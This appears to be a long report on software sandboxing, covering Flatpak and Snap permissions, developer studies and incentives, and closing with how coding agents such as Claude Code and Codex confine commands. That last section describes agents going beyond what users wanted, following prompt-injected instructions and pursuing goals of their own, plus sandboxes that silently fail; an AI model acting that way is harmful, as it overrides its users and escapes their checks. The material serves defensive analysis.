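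A volunteer packager who withholds access may break the program. The Flatpak of NordPass, a password manager, had no access to the user's files. Its import dialog showed only files inside the sandbox, so users first had to copy their password file there by hand. The NordPass snap had permission to access the home folder and importing worked, so the more secure Flatpak looked worse to users.

### Keyboards, microphones and X11

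Linux sandboxes had another problem besides file permissions in 2015, because most desktops still used X11. Any program that can show a window through X11 can also read what the user types into other programs and send them keystrokes. A sandboxed game could therefore type commands into an open terminal. Apple forbids sandboxed programs from doing this, but Flatpak could not just block X11, because programs needed it to show windows on those desktops.

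Wayland prevents programs from watching each other's input. One Flatpak setting uses Wayland where it is available and X11 elsewhere, so the same package with the same permissions can be much safer on one computer than on another.

Sound access had a similar flaw. With PulseAudio, the usual Linux sound service at the time, a program that could play music could also record from the microphone. *Flatpaks, sandboxes and security* (2018), a post by one of Flathub's founders, reported that a portal for microphone access was in development. An audio portal was still among the project's plans in August 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Flatpak Secures €508K to Bring Stronger Sandboxing to Linux Apps*.

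### Does an optional sandbox protect anyone?

Fedora's developers argued over the sandbox's value before most users had heard of it. In September 2015 they were discussing whether Fedora's graphical software centre should offer only xdg-apps. Under this proposal, people could still install ordinary packages by other means.

Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, thought that this exception defeated the purpose of sandboxing. In *Our sandboxed apps won't really protect users* (2015), he argued that people who write malware would not use the sandbox, so confining everyone else would achieve nothing. He compared the sandbox with the signatures on Windows and Java programs, which were optional, poorly understood by most users, and in his view taught people to ignore security questions. He later concluded that Fedora should either allow only sandboxed applications, "even if it means we lose most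 of our apps", or not bother with sandboxing.

Michael Stahl (2015) of Red Hat thought this overstated, writing in the same thread that far fewer people would install malware than popular, honest programs, particularly if the desktop offered a curated store. He saw a real danger in honest programs that open files from strangers, and argued that confining them limited the damage. Daniel Walsh (2015), also of Red Hat, added that a sandbox protects the desktop from the program inside it, whether or not other programs are sandboxed. He gave the example of keeping a flaw in Firefox from exposing the login keys stored in his home folder.

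Their colleague Owen Taylor, in a message that Travis (2015) quoted, called Catanzaro "unnecessarily alarmist and defeatist". Taylor argued that Fedora wanted to stop others from tricking people into installing software, while leaving people free to install whatever they liked. A sandbox would also let the software centre show programs from outside Fedora without giving each of them full access to the machine. Catanzaro conceded that this made the work worthwhile.

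Stahl and Walsh, however, had assumed that legitimate programs would run in tight sandboxes. If Firefox had access to the whole home folder, it could still read Walsh's keys.

Critics later made this point and accused Flatpak of giving users a "false sense of security". The 2018 post replied to one round of this criticism. It argued that a server program may need only one network port and one folder, but a desktop program needs the screen, sound, fonts, printers, joysticks and much more, and fails if the sandbox blocks any of them. Many programs had access to the home folder only because they used old toolkits that did not support portals. The post promised stricter rules for entering Flathub once portals covered more of these needs.

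The dispute resumed in 2022 in the comments of LWN, a Linux news site, where a commenter called jafd compared a sandbox that "doesn't quite protect you" to a counterfeit bulletproof vest. jafd argued that waiting to enforce strict rules was risky because software changes owners, and a new owner may add advertising or tracking in an update. atnot (2022), in *Distributors entering Flatpakland*, replied by asking what Flatpak's developers should have done instead. They could have offered only "a grand selection of five GNOME apps", put a red warning on every large program, or shipped broken programs until users removed Flatpak, but they could hardly have rewritten everyone's software themselves. atnot argued that UWP had shown the danger of forcing developers to change overnight, and that Flathub could tighten its rules once it had succeeded.

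Flathub had attracted thousands of programs by 2025, while UWP's uptake was weak. The sandbox was only one reason for UWP's weak uptake. But once a store is full of programs with broad permissions, those permissions are harder to tighten because users depend on the programs.

### What 283 programs showed

Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, of North Carolina State University, checked the critics' claims against the packages. In September 2020 they collected the manifests of all 919 programs on Flathub and all 2,264 in the Snap Store. The two collections were not comparable, because the Snap Store also carries server software and command-line tools, so they looked for programs that appeared in both. They matched 215 by name and 42 by the command that starts the program, and found another 26 by searching for similar names.

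They sorted the permissions of these 283 programs into groups, such as files, devices and network, and recorded whether each program had broad, narrow or no access in each group. They repeated the collection in July 2021 to see what had changed. They also checked whether a program's permissions would let it run code outside its sandbox, as Inkscape's Flatpak could by editing `.bashrc`.

By this test, 90.1 per cent of the snaps and 58.3 per cent of the Flatpaks had permissions that prevented escape. The Flatpaks that could escape had access either to the host's files (27.6 per cent of the 283) or to the whole home folder (14.1 per cent). The other 9.9 per cent of the snaps ran in classic mode, which has no sandbox, and could reach any of the user's files.

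The researchers saw this as progress, mainly because the traditional packages these formats replace had no sandbox at all. They also found that packagers usually chose narrow permissions when the system offered them. File access was the exception, with 43 per cent of Flatpaks having broad access and 34 per cent narrow access. Over the ten months, about 30.2 per cent of programs changed their permissions, and more than 90 per cent of the added permissions were narrow. The packager of Signal, a messaging program, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to a few named folders. Skype's snap moved from classic mode to strict mode. The researchers found no support for the claim that most programs had access to the host's files.

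A critic can still object that the study's measure of safety counts a strict snap as secure even if it can read every non-hidden document in the home folder. A chart in the study shows that about 78 per cent of strict snaps requested this access. An attacker who controlled such a program could steal tax returns without escaping the sandbox if the program also had network access, which was among the most common permissions. The measure also ignores the weakness of X11, on the grounds that users can avoid it by running Wayland, but many did not. A new narrow permission makes a program safer only if it replaces a broader one, and otherwise it adds access.

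The study also counted programs rather than users, so if the most popular programs had the broadest permissions, typical users were less protected than the percentages suggest. The researchers assumed that the sandboxing software itself worked, and they did not audit Bubblewrap.

Their last test says most about why packagers struggled. Where the two versions of a program disagreed about access to files or the network, an expert ran them to find out which was right:

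| Mistake in the package | Flatpak | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| Needed file access but lacked it | 10 | 7 |
| Had file access it did not need | 2 | 13 |
| Needed network access but lacked it | 9 | 0 |
| Had network access it did not need | 5 | 37 |

The game Mr. Rescue, for example, ran perfectly after the expert removed the snap's access to the home folder. The Flatpak of the game KBlocks could not download new themes because it had no network permission. Dunlap and colleagues described unnecessary and missing permissions as almost equally common, which is true of file permissions (15 unnecessary, 17 missing) but not of network permissions (42 unnecessary, 9 missing). Fifteen of the 37 unnecessary network permissions in snaps were in programs from the KDE desktop project that all had identical permission lists, which suggests that packagers had copied one list for all of them. These totals are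 minimums, because the method could not detect a mistake shared by both packages of a program.

### Flathub's reviewers and its safety labels

Flathub has since kept part of the promise to become stricter. Blaede's *Flathub Safety* describes how volunteers read each new program's manifest and ask the submitter to justify every broad permission. Automated tests reject some permissions outright, such as access to every service on D-Bus. An update that changes permissions waits for a person to review it. When Fedora's project leader suggested in February 2025 that nobody reviewed Flathub's packages, a contributor replied in *The Fedora Project Leader is willfully ignorant about Flathub* (2025) that developers more often told him its rules were stricter than elsewhere, sometimes annoyingly so. Reviewers can remove a careless permission, but if a program can't open files without broad access,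 the request is justified and the permission stays.

Flathub's website also turns each program's permissions into a safety label, and many programs are labelled "Potentially unsafe". A user complained in *"Potentially unsafe" label should be reserved for actual unsafe things* that "if everything is unsafe, nothing is unsafe", and that even careful developers got no more than "probably safe". The project admitted in reply that the labelling was overzealous, but explained that it reflects what a permission allows, not what the program does with it. In *Some feedback about the safety rating*, another user pointed out that developers could not improve their label when no portal existed for what their program needed. The label is accurate, but people see it so often that it does little to help them choose, much as Android users paid little attention to the permission lists shown during installation.

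No later study appears to have repeated the 2020–21 count, so recent claims about permissions rely on informal checks. *Summary of the discussion about Filter Fedora Flatpaks Atomic Desktops v2 proposal* reports that one participant in the Fedora debate looked at the first page of Flathub's most popular programs and found all of them marked unsafe. This fits the suspicion that popular programs have broader permissions, but the label also covers risks milder than access to the home folder.

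In July 2025 Catanzaro calculated from Flathub's statistics that 994 of its 3,438 programs used a runtime that no longer received security fixes. By then he had come to support Flathub and wanted Fedora to enable it by default (*Fedora Must (Carefully) Embrace Flathub*, 2025), but he wrote that too many of its programs subverted the sandbox entirely. One of his conditions was that Flathub phase out such holes except where a program technically required them. He wanted tight sandboxes because ordinary programs open untrusted files, though he knew of only one GNOME user whom an attacker had exploited, through a malicious video.

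### Security flaws and slow development

Even a program with tight permissions can escape if the sandboxing software has a flaw. In April 2026 the Flatpak project fixed four flaws, as Solar Designer (2026) reported in *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078*. The worst let a program leave the sandbox completely, access the host's files and run code on the host. The project then had to issue further releases to repair what that fix had broken. In August McVittie (2026) announced another round of fixes in *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities*, including one for an escape that gave full access to the host's files.

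The security firm Codean Labs audited Flatpak and found a sandbox escape that was very hard to fix. Sebastian Wick of Red Hat, who manages Flatpak's releases, described the work at a Linux conference in spring 2026. The main problem was that an attacker could trick Flatpak into following a path to the wrong file (Wick, 2026, *Flatpak and Portals*). The fix broke Steam and every program based on Chromium, and the team spent a week on repairs. Wick also said that the project was receiving worthless security reports written by language models, but that the models now found real flaws too.

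Few people work on Flatpak development. In *The Future of Flatpak*, the summary of his 2025 talk, Wick (2025) wrote that development had "slowed down significantly". Maintainers had left, and proposed features waited months or years for review. By spring 2026 he and a few others were reviewing proposals again and had resumed regular releases, but 15 years of accumulated code still made large changes impractical.

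The USB portal shows why broad permissions last so long. Programs that use USB devices once needed permission to access every device on the computer. The newer portal lets the user grant access to one device, but a package that drops the broad permission stops working on older systems without the portal. Flatpak's developers therefore added *conditional permissions*, which let a packager request access to all devices only on systems that lack the portal. Wick called this "not great, but backwards compatible".

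Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund is now investing €508,640 in some of the missing pieces, with work continuing to the end of 2027. The plans include separating permission to play sound from permission to record it, and letting a program connect to the internet without reaching other devices in the home. In 2026 a Flatpak's network permission still allowed both kinds of connection.

In *Flatpak Next*, Wick and fellow maintainer Adrian Vovk have also proposed a successor that would break compatibility with existing packages but run alongside them. They suggest that only programs from sources the user trusts could run unconfined, and that everything else would always be completely sandboxed. This is close to the choice Catanzaro put to Fedora in 2015, except that users would decide which sources to exempt. The proposal has no timeline.

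## Why users and developers turned confinement down

On every desktop system, some developers and packagers loosened the sandbox, or did without one, where the rules allowed it. The surveys of Mac programs and the North Carolina study of Flatpaks and snaps recorded those choices but not the reasons. In a few smaller studies, researchers looked for the reasons by interviewing users about their programs and watching programmers write sandboxes. An economic argument that predates Apple's rule suggests many developers would have refused even an easy-to-use sandbox.

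### Thirteen Linux users and the programs they gave up

In her lecture *Can We Make People Value IT security?*, Sasse (2017) summarised interviews that she, Steve Dodier-Lazaro, Ingolf Becker and Jens Krinke had held with 13 desktop users. The team recruited them through a Linux community on Reddit. All used Xubuntu, a variant of Ubuntu, and eight wrote code. Half of the interviews lasted longer than 74 minutes.

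The researchers told participants that the study was about multitasking. People who know an interviewer cares about security tend to claim they care too, and the team wanted to hear which reasons came up unprompted. The researchers revealed the real subject near the end. They discarded 18 vague, contradictory or hypothetical statements and analysed the remaining 201, which participants had justified or backed with past experience.

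Participants rarely cited security as a reason for abandoning a program. Eleven participants gave 21 reasons, most often that the program had become slow or buggy or used too much memory. Five had dropped a program because it lacked a feature, which an update had removed in four cases. Only one person named security without prompting, and two more did so after the interviewers accidentally revealed that security was the subject.

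The participants used 73 plugins in total, including 46 for web browsers and 14 for code editors. Six of the eight people who discussed code editors had added plugins to theirs, but nobody had any for a music or video player. The researchers concluded that losing plugins would mostly hurt people who use computers for productive work, and that people could do without them more easily on phones, where they mainly watch, listen and read. However, a sandbox would take away fewer than 73 plugins, because browsers such as Chrome confine web pages and still offer extensions.

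The interviewers then asked what participants would think if a developer removed a feature "for security reasons". Eight of the eleven people they asked called that a good reason, and none called it unacceptable. Their predictions of what they would do were much less favourable:

| Reaction to losing a feature for security | Times given |
|---|---|
| Switch to another program | 4 |
| Accept the update | 3 |
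| Stay on the old, insecure version | 2 |
| Depends on the feature or the developer | 2 |

When the interviewers gave no security reason for the removal, participants chose the new version about half the time. The difference may come from how they understood the word "security". Six assumed something had already gone wrong, such as a break-in or a flaw in the program, and only one wondered whether the feature itself might be dangerous. A developer who removes a feature to fit a sandbox is guarding against an attack that has not happened, but customers may hear the announcement as an admission of fault.

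Interviews with thirteen people can show that a reason exists and how someone reasons from it, but not how common it is. The researchers acknowledged that the group was too small for statistical significance, yet they claimed that participants were four times as likely to ignore a security update as another update that removed a feature. The security figure in that comparison is based on only two answers. Linux enthusiasts who write code depend on plugins more than most people do, so ordinary users would probably resist a sandbox less than this group. The questions about lost features were also largely hypothetical, and nobody tried a sandboxed program. The finding that participants rarely thought of security is better supported, because the cover story removed the usual pressure to mention it and the group included two security experts.

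The team placed the responsibility on sandbox designers. They thought the restrictions unfairly burdened developers, who had to drop features and then explain why. They wanted designers to find safe ways to support the blocked features, and suggested that app stores could distribute plugins after checking them as they check programs. Sasse went further in her lecture and argued that sandboxes should be deployed only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

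### How few programs confine themselves

A programmer can also confine a program from the inside, by adding code that gives up rights the program will not need. Alhindi and Hallett (2024) measured how often programmers do this in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*. In 2023 they searched the source code of about 162,000 packages from the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora and two other Unix-like systems, OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

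The systems offer different tools. Seccomp, the Linux filter that Flatpak and Snap also use, lets a programmer allow or refuse each system call separately and check its arguments. OpenBSD's Pledge is much coarser, since the programmer names a few groups of operations, and one group for basic input and output covers 69 system calls. A companion tool, Unveil, limits the program to listed folders. FreeBSD's Capsicum cuts a program off from the wider system and limits what it can do with the files and connections it already has open.

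| System | Packages that confine themselves | Packages that depend on one that does | Confined processes just after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 0.68% | 17.0% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 0.62% | 37.3% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 1.48% | 24.7% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 0.14% | 45.2% | 3 of 47 |

Alhindi and Hallett put direct use at under 1 per cent, which is true of the four systems together (about 0.6 per cent) but not of OpenBSD. Even these counts are inflated, since 97 of Debian's 104 browser packages are versions of Firefox. The figures for indirect use are a poor measure of protection. A package counts if it relies on a confined program for even a small task, so a terminal program can qualify because one of its dependencies uses the SSH client, a tool for logging in to other machines. The search also did not cover sandboxes applied from outside a program, such as Flatpak's, and its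 total includes packages that contain only documentation.

In the last column of the table, few OpenBSD packages confine themselves, but a much larger share of the processes that run after start-up do. Most of the packages are written outside the OpenBSD project, while the processes come largely from the project's own developers. Because they write both the programs and the sandbox, they know what each program needs and can change either one when something breaks.

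Outside programmers have more work to do. To confine gmid, a small server, its developer wrote 549 lines of code for Seccomp, 96 for Pledge and Unveil, and 28 for Capsicum. He also had to split the program in two. With Seccomp and Capsicum, any program that gmid started would have inherited its limits. The same rule stopped the code editor's compiler from working on the Mac. Pledge is a coarse tool, but new programs do not inherit its limits, so in this case he could confine both halves and get a tighter result.

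Many developers who used Seccomp took care over it, and about four in five of the Linux packages that used it also checked the arguments the program passed to system calls, which is the harder part of the job. But other developers copied their lists of system calls. The developer of xwallpaper, which sets the desktop background, used Seccomp to reproduce Pledge's 69 calls one by one. Flatpak took its list of dangerous calls from an earlier project, which had drawn on another project's list.

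### Seven developers and a 115-line program

To see where programmers go wrong, Alhindi and Hallett (*Playing in the Sandbox*, 2025) gave seven developers with Seccomp experience an hour each to confine the same 115-line program. The program checks every few seconds whether a remote server is reachable, writes the result to a log file, and renames the file when it grows too long. The developers thought aloud as they worked and could consult anything they liked.

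The researchers expected similar solutions because the program was short and had no hidden behaviour, but they got seven different designs. The six that worked all blocked everything except a list of permitted calls, and the lists ranged from 9 calls to 27. The developers added between 19 and 298 lines of code, in one case more than twice the length of the program they were protecting. Four placed the sandbox just before the program's main loop and three at the start.

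Some of the differences were justified. One developer's list was long because it covered several kinds of processor and several versions of the system's libraries. Two other developers made sandboxes that were clearly too loose. They had recorded the program's system calls as it ran and allowed all of them, even those it uses only while starting. Their lists allowed 15 calls the program did not need, including the one that starts another program, which is one of the first things an attacker would want.

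One of these two gave the recording to ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which he noticed and corrected. The second stopped the program after a few rounds because it blocked the renaming of the log file, which had been too short to need renaming during the recording. He needed a hint to find the fault and took longer than anyone else who finished. Recordings miss anything that doesn't happen while they are being made, including rare errors, and Microsoft's profiler for Win32 app isolation has the same weakness. Two of the six working sandboxes blocked the call that the program needs to exit after a failure.

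Only one of the developers restricted the arguments to the system calls he had allowed. Others judged the calls they still allowed harmless, or did not want to revise the filter every time the program changed. One pointed out that a strict filter would fail if the server moved to a newer type of network address. Nobody reorganised the program to open its files first and then give up the right to open more, which would have allowed a much tighter sandbox. The developer with the strictest filter said he did not want to modify a whole program just to use Seccomp properly.

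Alhindi and Hallett called their sample tiny and did not claim that the results generalise. Their participants also worked under time pressure on unfamiliar code, whereas a program's own author would know it better and could return to the problem later. But all seven participants had used the tool before, and the task was far simpler than confining a desktop program. When the Linux developers discussed Seccomp's filters in 2011, Linus Torvalds, who leads work on the kernel, objected that blocking a single call, `ioctl`, would make a modern graphical program impossible.

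### Who should write the policy

Both studies are evidence against having each program's developer write the detailed policy. The developer knows what the program is for but not everything its libraries do, and an outside packager knows even less. The OpenBSD figures support having the platform's maker write the rules, at least for the programs it supplies, and leaving outside developers only a few choices, described in terms of what the program does.

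*SoK* (2024), a survey of 211 research systems and 61 mainstream systems that divide software into confined parts, also found the practice far from common in ordinary engineering and called for simpler ways to define policies. Some participants in the Seccomp trial wanted to attach limits to a particular function, next to its code, instead of writing one list for the whole program, and *Threadbox* (2025) follows up on that idea. Alhindi and Hallett had also suggested making security the default, as in Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs. A Deno program starts with no access to files or the network, and its developer has to ask for each kind of access.

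A simple policy language is not enough to get developers to sandbox their programs. Apple wrote the policy for Mac programs itself, yet many developers left the sandbox out of the versions they offered outside the Mac App Store. Pledge takes only a line or two of code in simple cases, but fewer than 2 per cent of OpenBSD's packages use it. Difficulty explains some bad or missing sandboxes, though many developers who could have done the work evidently had little reason to.

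### The developer pays and the user benefits

The economic explanation is that a developer who confines a program has to do the extra work and deal with any features that break, while the benefit goes to users whose files an attacker would otherwise have reached. Users cannot see that benefit when they choose a program, because a sandboxed program looks the same as any other until an attack, and often after one. They can see that a rival without a sandbox still has the feature.

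Before the Mac App Store opened, Anderson, Bonneau and Stajano had already argued in *Inglorious Installers* (2010) that desktops lacked effective sandboxing for economic rather than technical reasons, since phones had it. They ranked ten platforms, including desktop systems, phones, browsers and social networks, by how far each confined its applications and how easily users could tell what an application was doing. Platforms of the same kind ranked close together, with much larger gaps between kinds. They admitted that the rankings were subjective. Phones also differed from desktops in having no older programs that sandboxing could break.

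They named three problems familiar from economics:

- *Externalities* are costs that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. Windows developers used to overwrite shared system files with their own versions, which was cheap for them and broke other people's programs.
- *Asymmetric information* means that the seller knows more than the buyer. The buyer of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, but a program can steal data for years without the user noticing.
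- *Moral hazard* arises when those who could prevent a loss do not have to pay for it. A store that checks nothing leaves the cost of bad software with its customers.

Users choose a platform for its programs, and developers choose it for its users, so the platform's maker also has good reason to keep development easy, especially while the platform is growing. This helps explain why Microsoft opened its store to programs with full user authority after stricter terms had attracted few developers.

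The Cambridge researchers proposed making developers or sellers liable for harm, selling insurance against it, and giving honest developers ways to signal that they had taken care. They treated a sandbox as one such signal, because it takes effort and makes misbehaviour easier to detect. It would also make certification cheaper, since an examiner would have less to rule out. They warned that strict liability might discourage people from releasing new software. They also warned that signals can attract dishonest people, citing research that found websites with a privacy certificate were more likely to be malicious than sites without one.

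### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two rival code editors, Alder and Birch, each have 10,000 customers who pay $50 a year. All the figures here are invented. A sandbox costs its developer $40,000 a year in extra work and breaks plugins that 1,500 of each editor's customers rely on. Those customers switch if the rival still supports the plugins, and otherwise stay. Alder's yearly income, after paying for any sandbox, is then:

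| | Birch has no sandbox | Birch has a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder has no sandbox** | $500,000 | $575,000 |
| **Alder has a sandbox** | $385,000 | $460,000 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns $115,000 more without a sandbox, because a sandbox would cost it $75,000 in subscriptions and $40,000 in extra work. Agreeing to sandbox together would not solve the problem, because each company would then earn $460,000 instead of $500,000.

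Suppose that a sandbox saves each customer an average of $12 a year in losses from attacks, or $120,000 for each editor. Suppose also that the plugins are worth $20 a year to each of the 1,500 people who need them, or $30,000. If both editors were sandboxed, each editor's customers and developer would together come out $50,000 ahead after the $40,000 of work, but neither company will build the sandbox.

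If customers could see the protection, the outcome might change. Alder could charge $60 and still leave customers who do not use plugins $2 better off. It would lose its 1,500 plugin users but break even after attracting 500 of Birch's other customers.

The example can also support the opposite conclusion. If the plugins were worth $100 a year to each person who needs them, losing them would cost $150,000, more than the sandbox saves. The developers would then be right to refuse, and a rule forcing them to comply would do harm. This is Sasse's point about costs and benefits. None of these studies measured either for a real program, so the incentive argument can explain why developers refuse, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

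### When nobody can avoid the rule

If both editors have to use a sandbox and customers have no other choice of editor, Alder gets $460,000 if it complies and nothing if it doesn't. It therefore complies, and loses no customers to Birch. The iPhone came close to this situation because Apple controlled all distribution. Anderson and colleagues thought this control also let Apple afford to check applications. They were willing to accept more market power where it led a company to take responsibility for safety, provided that someone watched the company closely.

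Mac developers could avoid the sandbox requirement by leaving Apple's store. If Alder left and won no customers from Birch, it would still save more than it lost if it lost fewer than 800 customers, because 800 subscriptions bring in the $40,000 that the sandbox costs. Any store commission would make leaving more attractive. A well-known program can therefore leave where an obscure one cannot, which fits Panic's warning to smaller developers. The Cambridge researchers had thought that Apple might eventually enforce its sandbox by default if enough programs adopted it voluntarily, but Apple did not do so outside the store.

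Android 6.0 stopped applications from demanding all their permissions at installation and made them ask while running. Platforms often give developers time to adopt such policies, and in this case they had three years. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2025) tracked over 13,600 applications through the change. According to the University of Maryland, where the research was done, the applications that delayed were asking for many permissions they did not need, in order to sell data or show personalised advertisements. As the incentive argument predicts, the developers with the most to lose from the change delayed longest.

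Smith Brain Trust (2019), a publication of the university's business school, reported that users gave the late adopters lower ratings once they switched to the new system, which pushed their applications down the store's lists and reduced downloads. Protection is therefore not always invisible to users. But the new system showed them a request whenever an application wanted their data, while a sandbox that silently blocks an attack shows them nothing similar.

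### When confinement costs the user nothing

If the sandbox breaks no feature, the 1,500 customers stay and Alder's loss shrinks from $115,000 to $40,000. The company still has no reason to ship the sandbox unless it gains something in return or has already done the work. Having already done the work may explain why 53 Mac programs in the Hamburg study kept their sandbox on MacUpdate. Their developers had already built one to enter the store, so they only had to consider whether keeping it meant losing a feature.

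OpenBSD's developers confined its start-up processes without a sales motive. The project gives its system away and is known for putting security first, and the confinement removes no feature its users would miss. Commercial browser makers had a reputation to protect, and they would soon have lost it if their browsers had let web pages take over the machine. Anderson and colleagues counted Chrome's sandbox as a voluntary signal of security, although Google confined only the processes that handled web pages.

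## Coding agents, their prompts and their sandboxes, 2025–2026

Coding agents without a sandbox kept stopping to ask users for permission, so users could often tell whether an agent had one. This gave the makers a commercial reason to sandbox their products. Most developers of desktop programs had lacked that reason, because their customers could rarely tell whether a program ran in a sandbox. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor's maker had all built sandboxes for their agents, though they disagreed about whether to turn them on for everyone.

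### How a coding agent acts on a developer's machine

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that writes and changes software. The developer starts it in a project folder and types a task, such as repairing a failing test. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It sends the task to a language model, with a list of tools the model may use. These include reading a file, editing a file and running a *shell command*, a line of text like those that programmers type into a terminal.
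2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, for example to run the project's tests.
3. The agent carries out the request on the developer's machine and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model makes its next request, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished.

A coding agent's commands run with the user's authority, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The agent can therefore use every tool the developer has installed, which accounts for much of its value, and open every file the developer can open. The code editor in the earlier example started a few programs that the editor's own developer had chosen. A coding agent can start any program, and the model picks each command only after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody could write a short list of entitlements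 for it in advance.

A conventional program usually becomes dangerous when an attacker exploits an error in its code, but a coding agent can do damage without any such error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four ways this can happen. The model may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads (*prompt injection*). It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. NVIDIA considers prompt injection the main threat, since agents read code and documents written by strangers.

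The first safeguard that makers of coding agents used was the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked before changing a file or running a command, except for a few harmless commands such as `echo`. Prompts suit a program whose actions nobody can predict, because the user sees each command before deciding whether to allow it. They also need no support from the operating system and break none of the developer's tools, since an approved command runs as if the developer had typed it. But the user sees only the text of the command, which may do more than its name suggests, and after approval nothing limits what the command does.

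### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of its prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high rate does not prove that people had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task, so they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth considering.

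Haugland (2026) wrote in Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that users inspect approval requests less carefully as the requests accumulate, and that this gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts.

Anthropic also funded an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

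The testers may have been less careful than at work because none of their own files were at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those with the longest sessions may have differed in other ways. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts protect a typical user.

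Many users also removed the prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly as broad because a script can do almost anything. It did not make clear whether these were shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts entirely. That figure includes any sessions run inside a container or a virtual machine, where skipping prompts is less dangerous.

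These figures are for one product. Anthropic gathered the usage data, commissioned the experiment, and published both to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automatic check. The findings support that decision, but they also reflect badly on the safeguard it had relied on until then.

### How four products confine commands

Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code and Cursor sandbox the commands that the model chooses, while the agent program runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, can work this way or run entirely inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files that shares the host's kernel. Sandboxing only the commands avoids many of the problems that the sandboxed code editor had. The agent keeps its settings, file access and connection to the model, and when a command fails, it can ask the user for permission to run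 that one command outside the sandbox.

Cursor's engineers considered Apple's App Sandbox for the Mac and rejected it. They would have had to sign every program the agent might run, and a program that the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust placed in Cursor. Containers on a Mac would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. The engineers therefore chose Seatbelt, the older mechanism beneath the App Sandbox. Apple had deprecated direct use of it in 2016, but Chrome and other large programs still depended on it.

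The comparison below uses the makers' descriptions of their own products, published by December 2026. These descriptions date from different months, and the products' defaults change often.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of description | June 2026 | October 2026 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No | Yes, when version 2.0 introduced it | No |
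| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt or a container |
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap | Landlock and seccomp | A container |
| Mechanism on Windows | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 | The Linux one inside WSL2 | The Linux one inside WSL2 | Its own sandbox, or a container |
| Where commands may write | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` and the agent's settings | Project and temporary folders, except some settings files | Project folder, except some settings files | Project folder |
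| Network access | None until the user approves or enables it | None until the user approves a domain | None until the user approves it | Open in the default macOS profile |
| Main setting | `--sandbox danger-full-access` turns it off | `sandbox.enabled` turns it on | "Ask Every Time" brings back prompts for every action | `--sandbox` turns it on |

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

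OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user. A user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so that Codex works within the sandbox's limits without asking. Another option, which OpenAI marks "not recommended", removes both. OpenAI recommends the default mode only for folders under version control, where a developer can undo a bad change. For other folders it recommends a mode in which Codex can read files but not edit them.

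All four products restrict writing more than reading. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users can list files that commands may not read, but the list starts empty. The network limit keeps the secrets on the machine. Claude Code sends all connections through a *proxy*, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the domains the user has approved. Gemini CLI's default profile on the Mac has no such limit, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, so it can stop a command from damaging files elsewhere on the disk but not from sending them over the network. Users can select stricter profiles.

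Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover the whole product. Its own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and helper processes such as local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other programs and services, run with the user's full access. Mac programs on MacUpdate that had unsandboxed helpers left a similar gap. Anthropic advises people who want one boundary around everything to run the entire agent in a container or virtual machine.

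A user may also believe the sandbox is on when it isn't. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' sandboxes may fail silently inside containers, which often lack the kernel features the sandboxes need. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a security policy blocks Bubblewrap until the user adds an exception for it. Thread titles on Cursor's forum suggest that its users reported similar trouble in May 2026, including a Linux sandbox that would not start.

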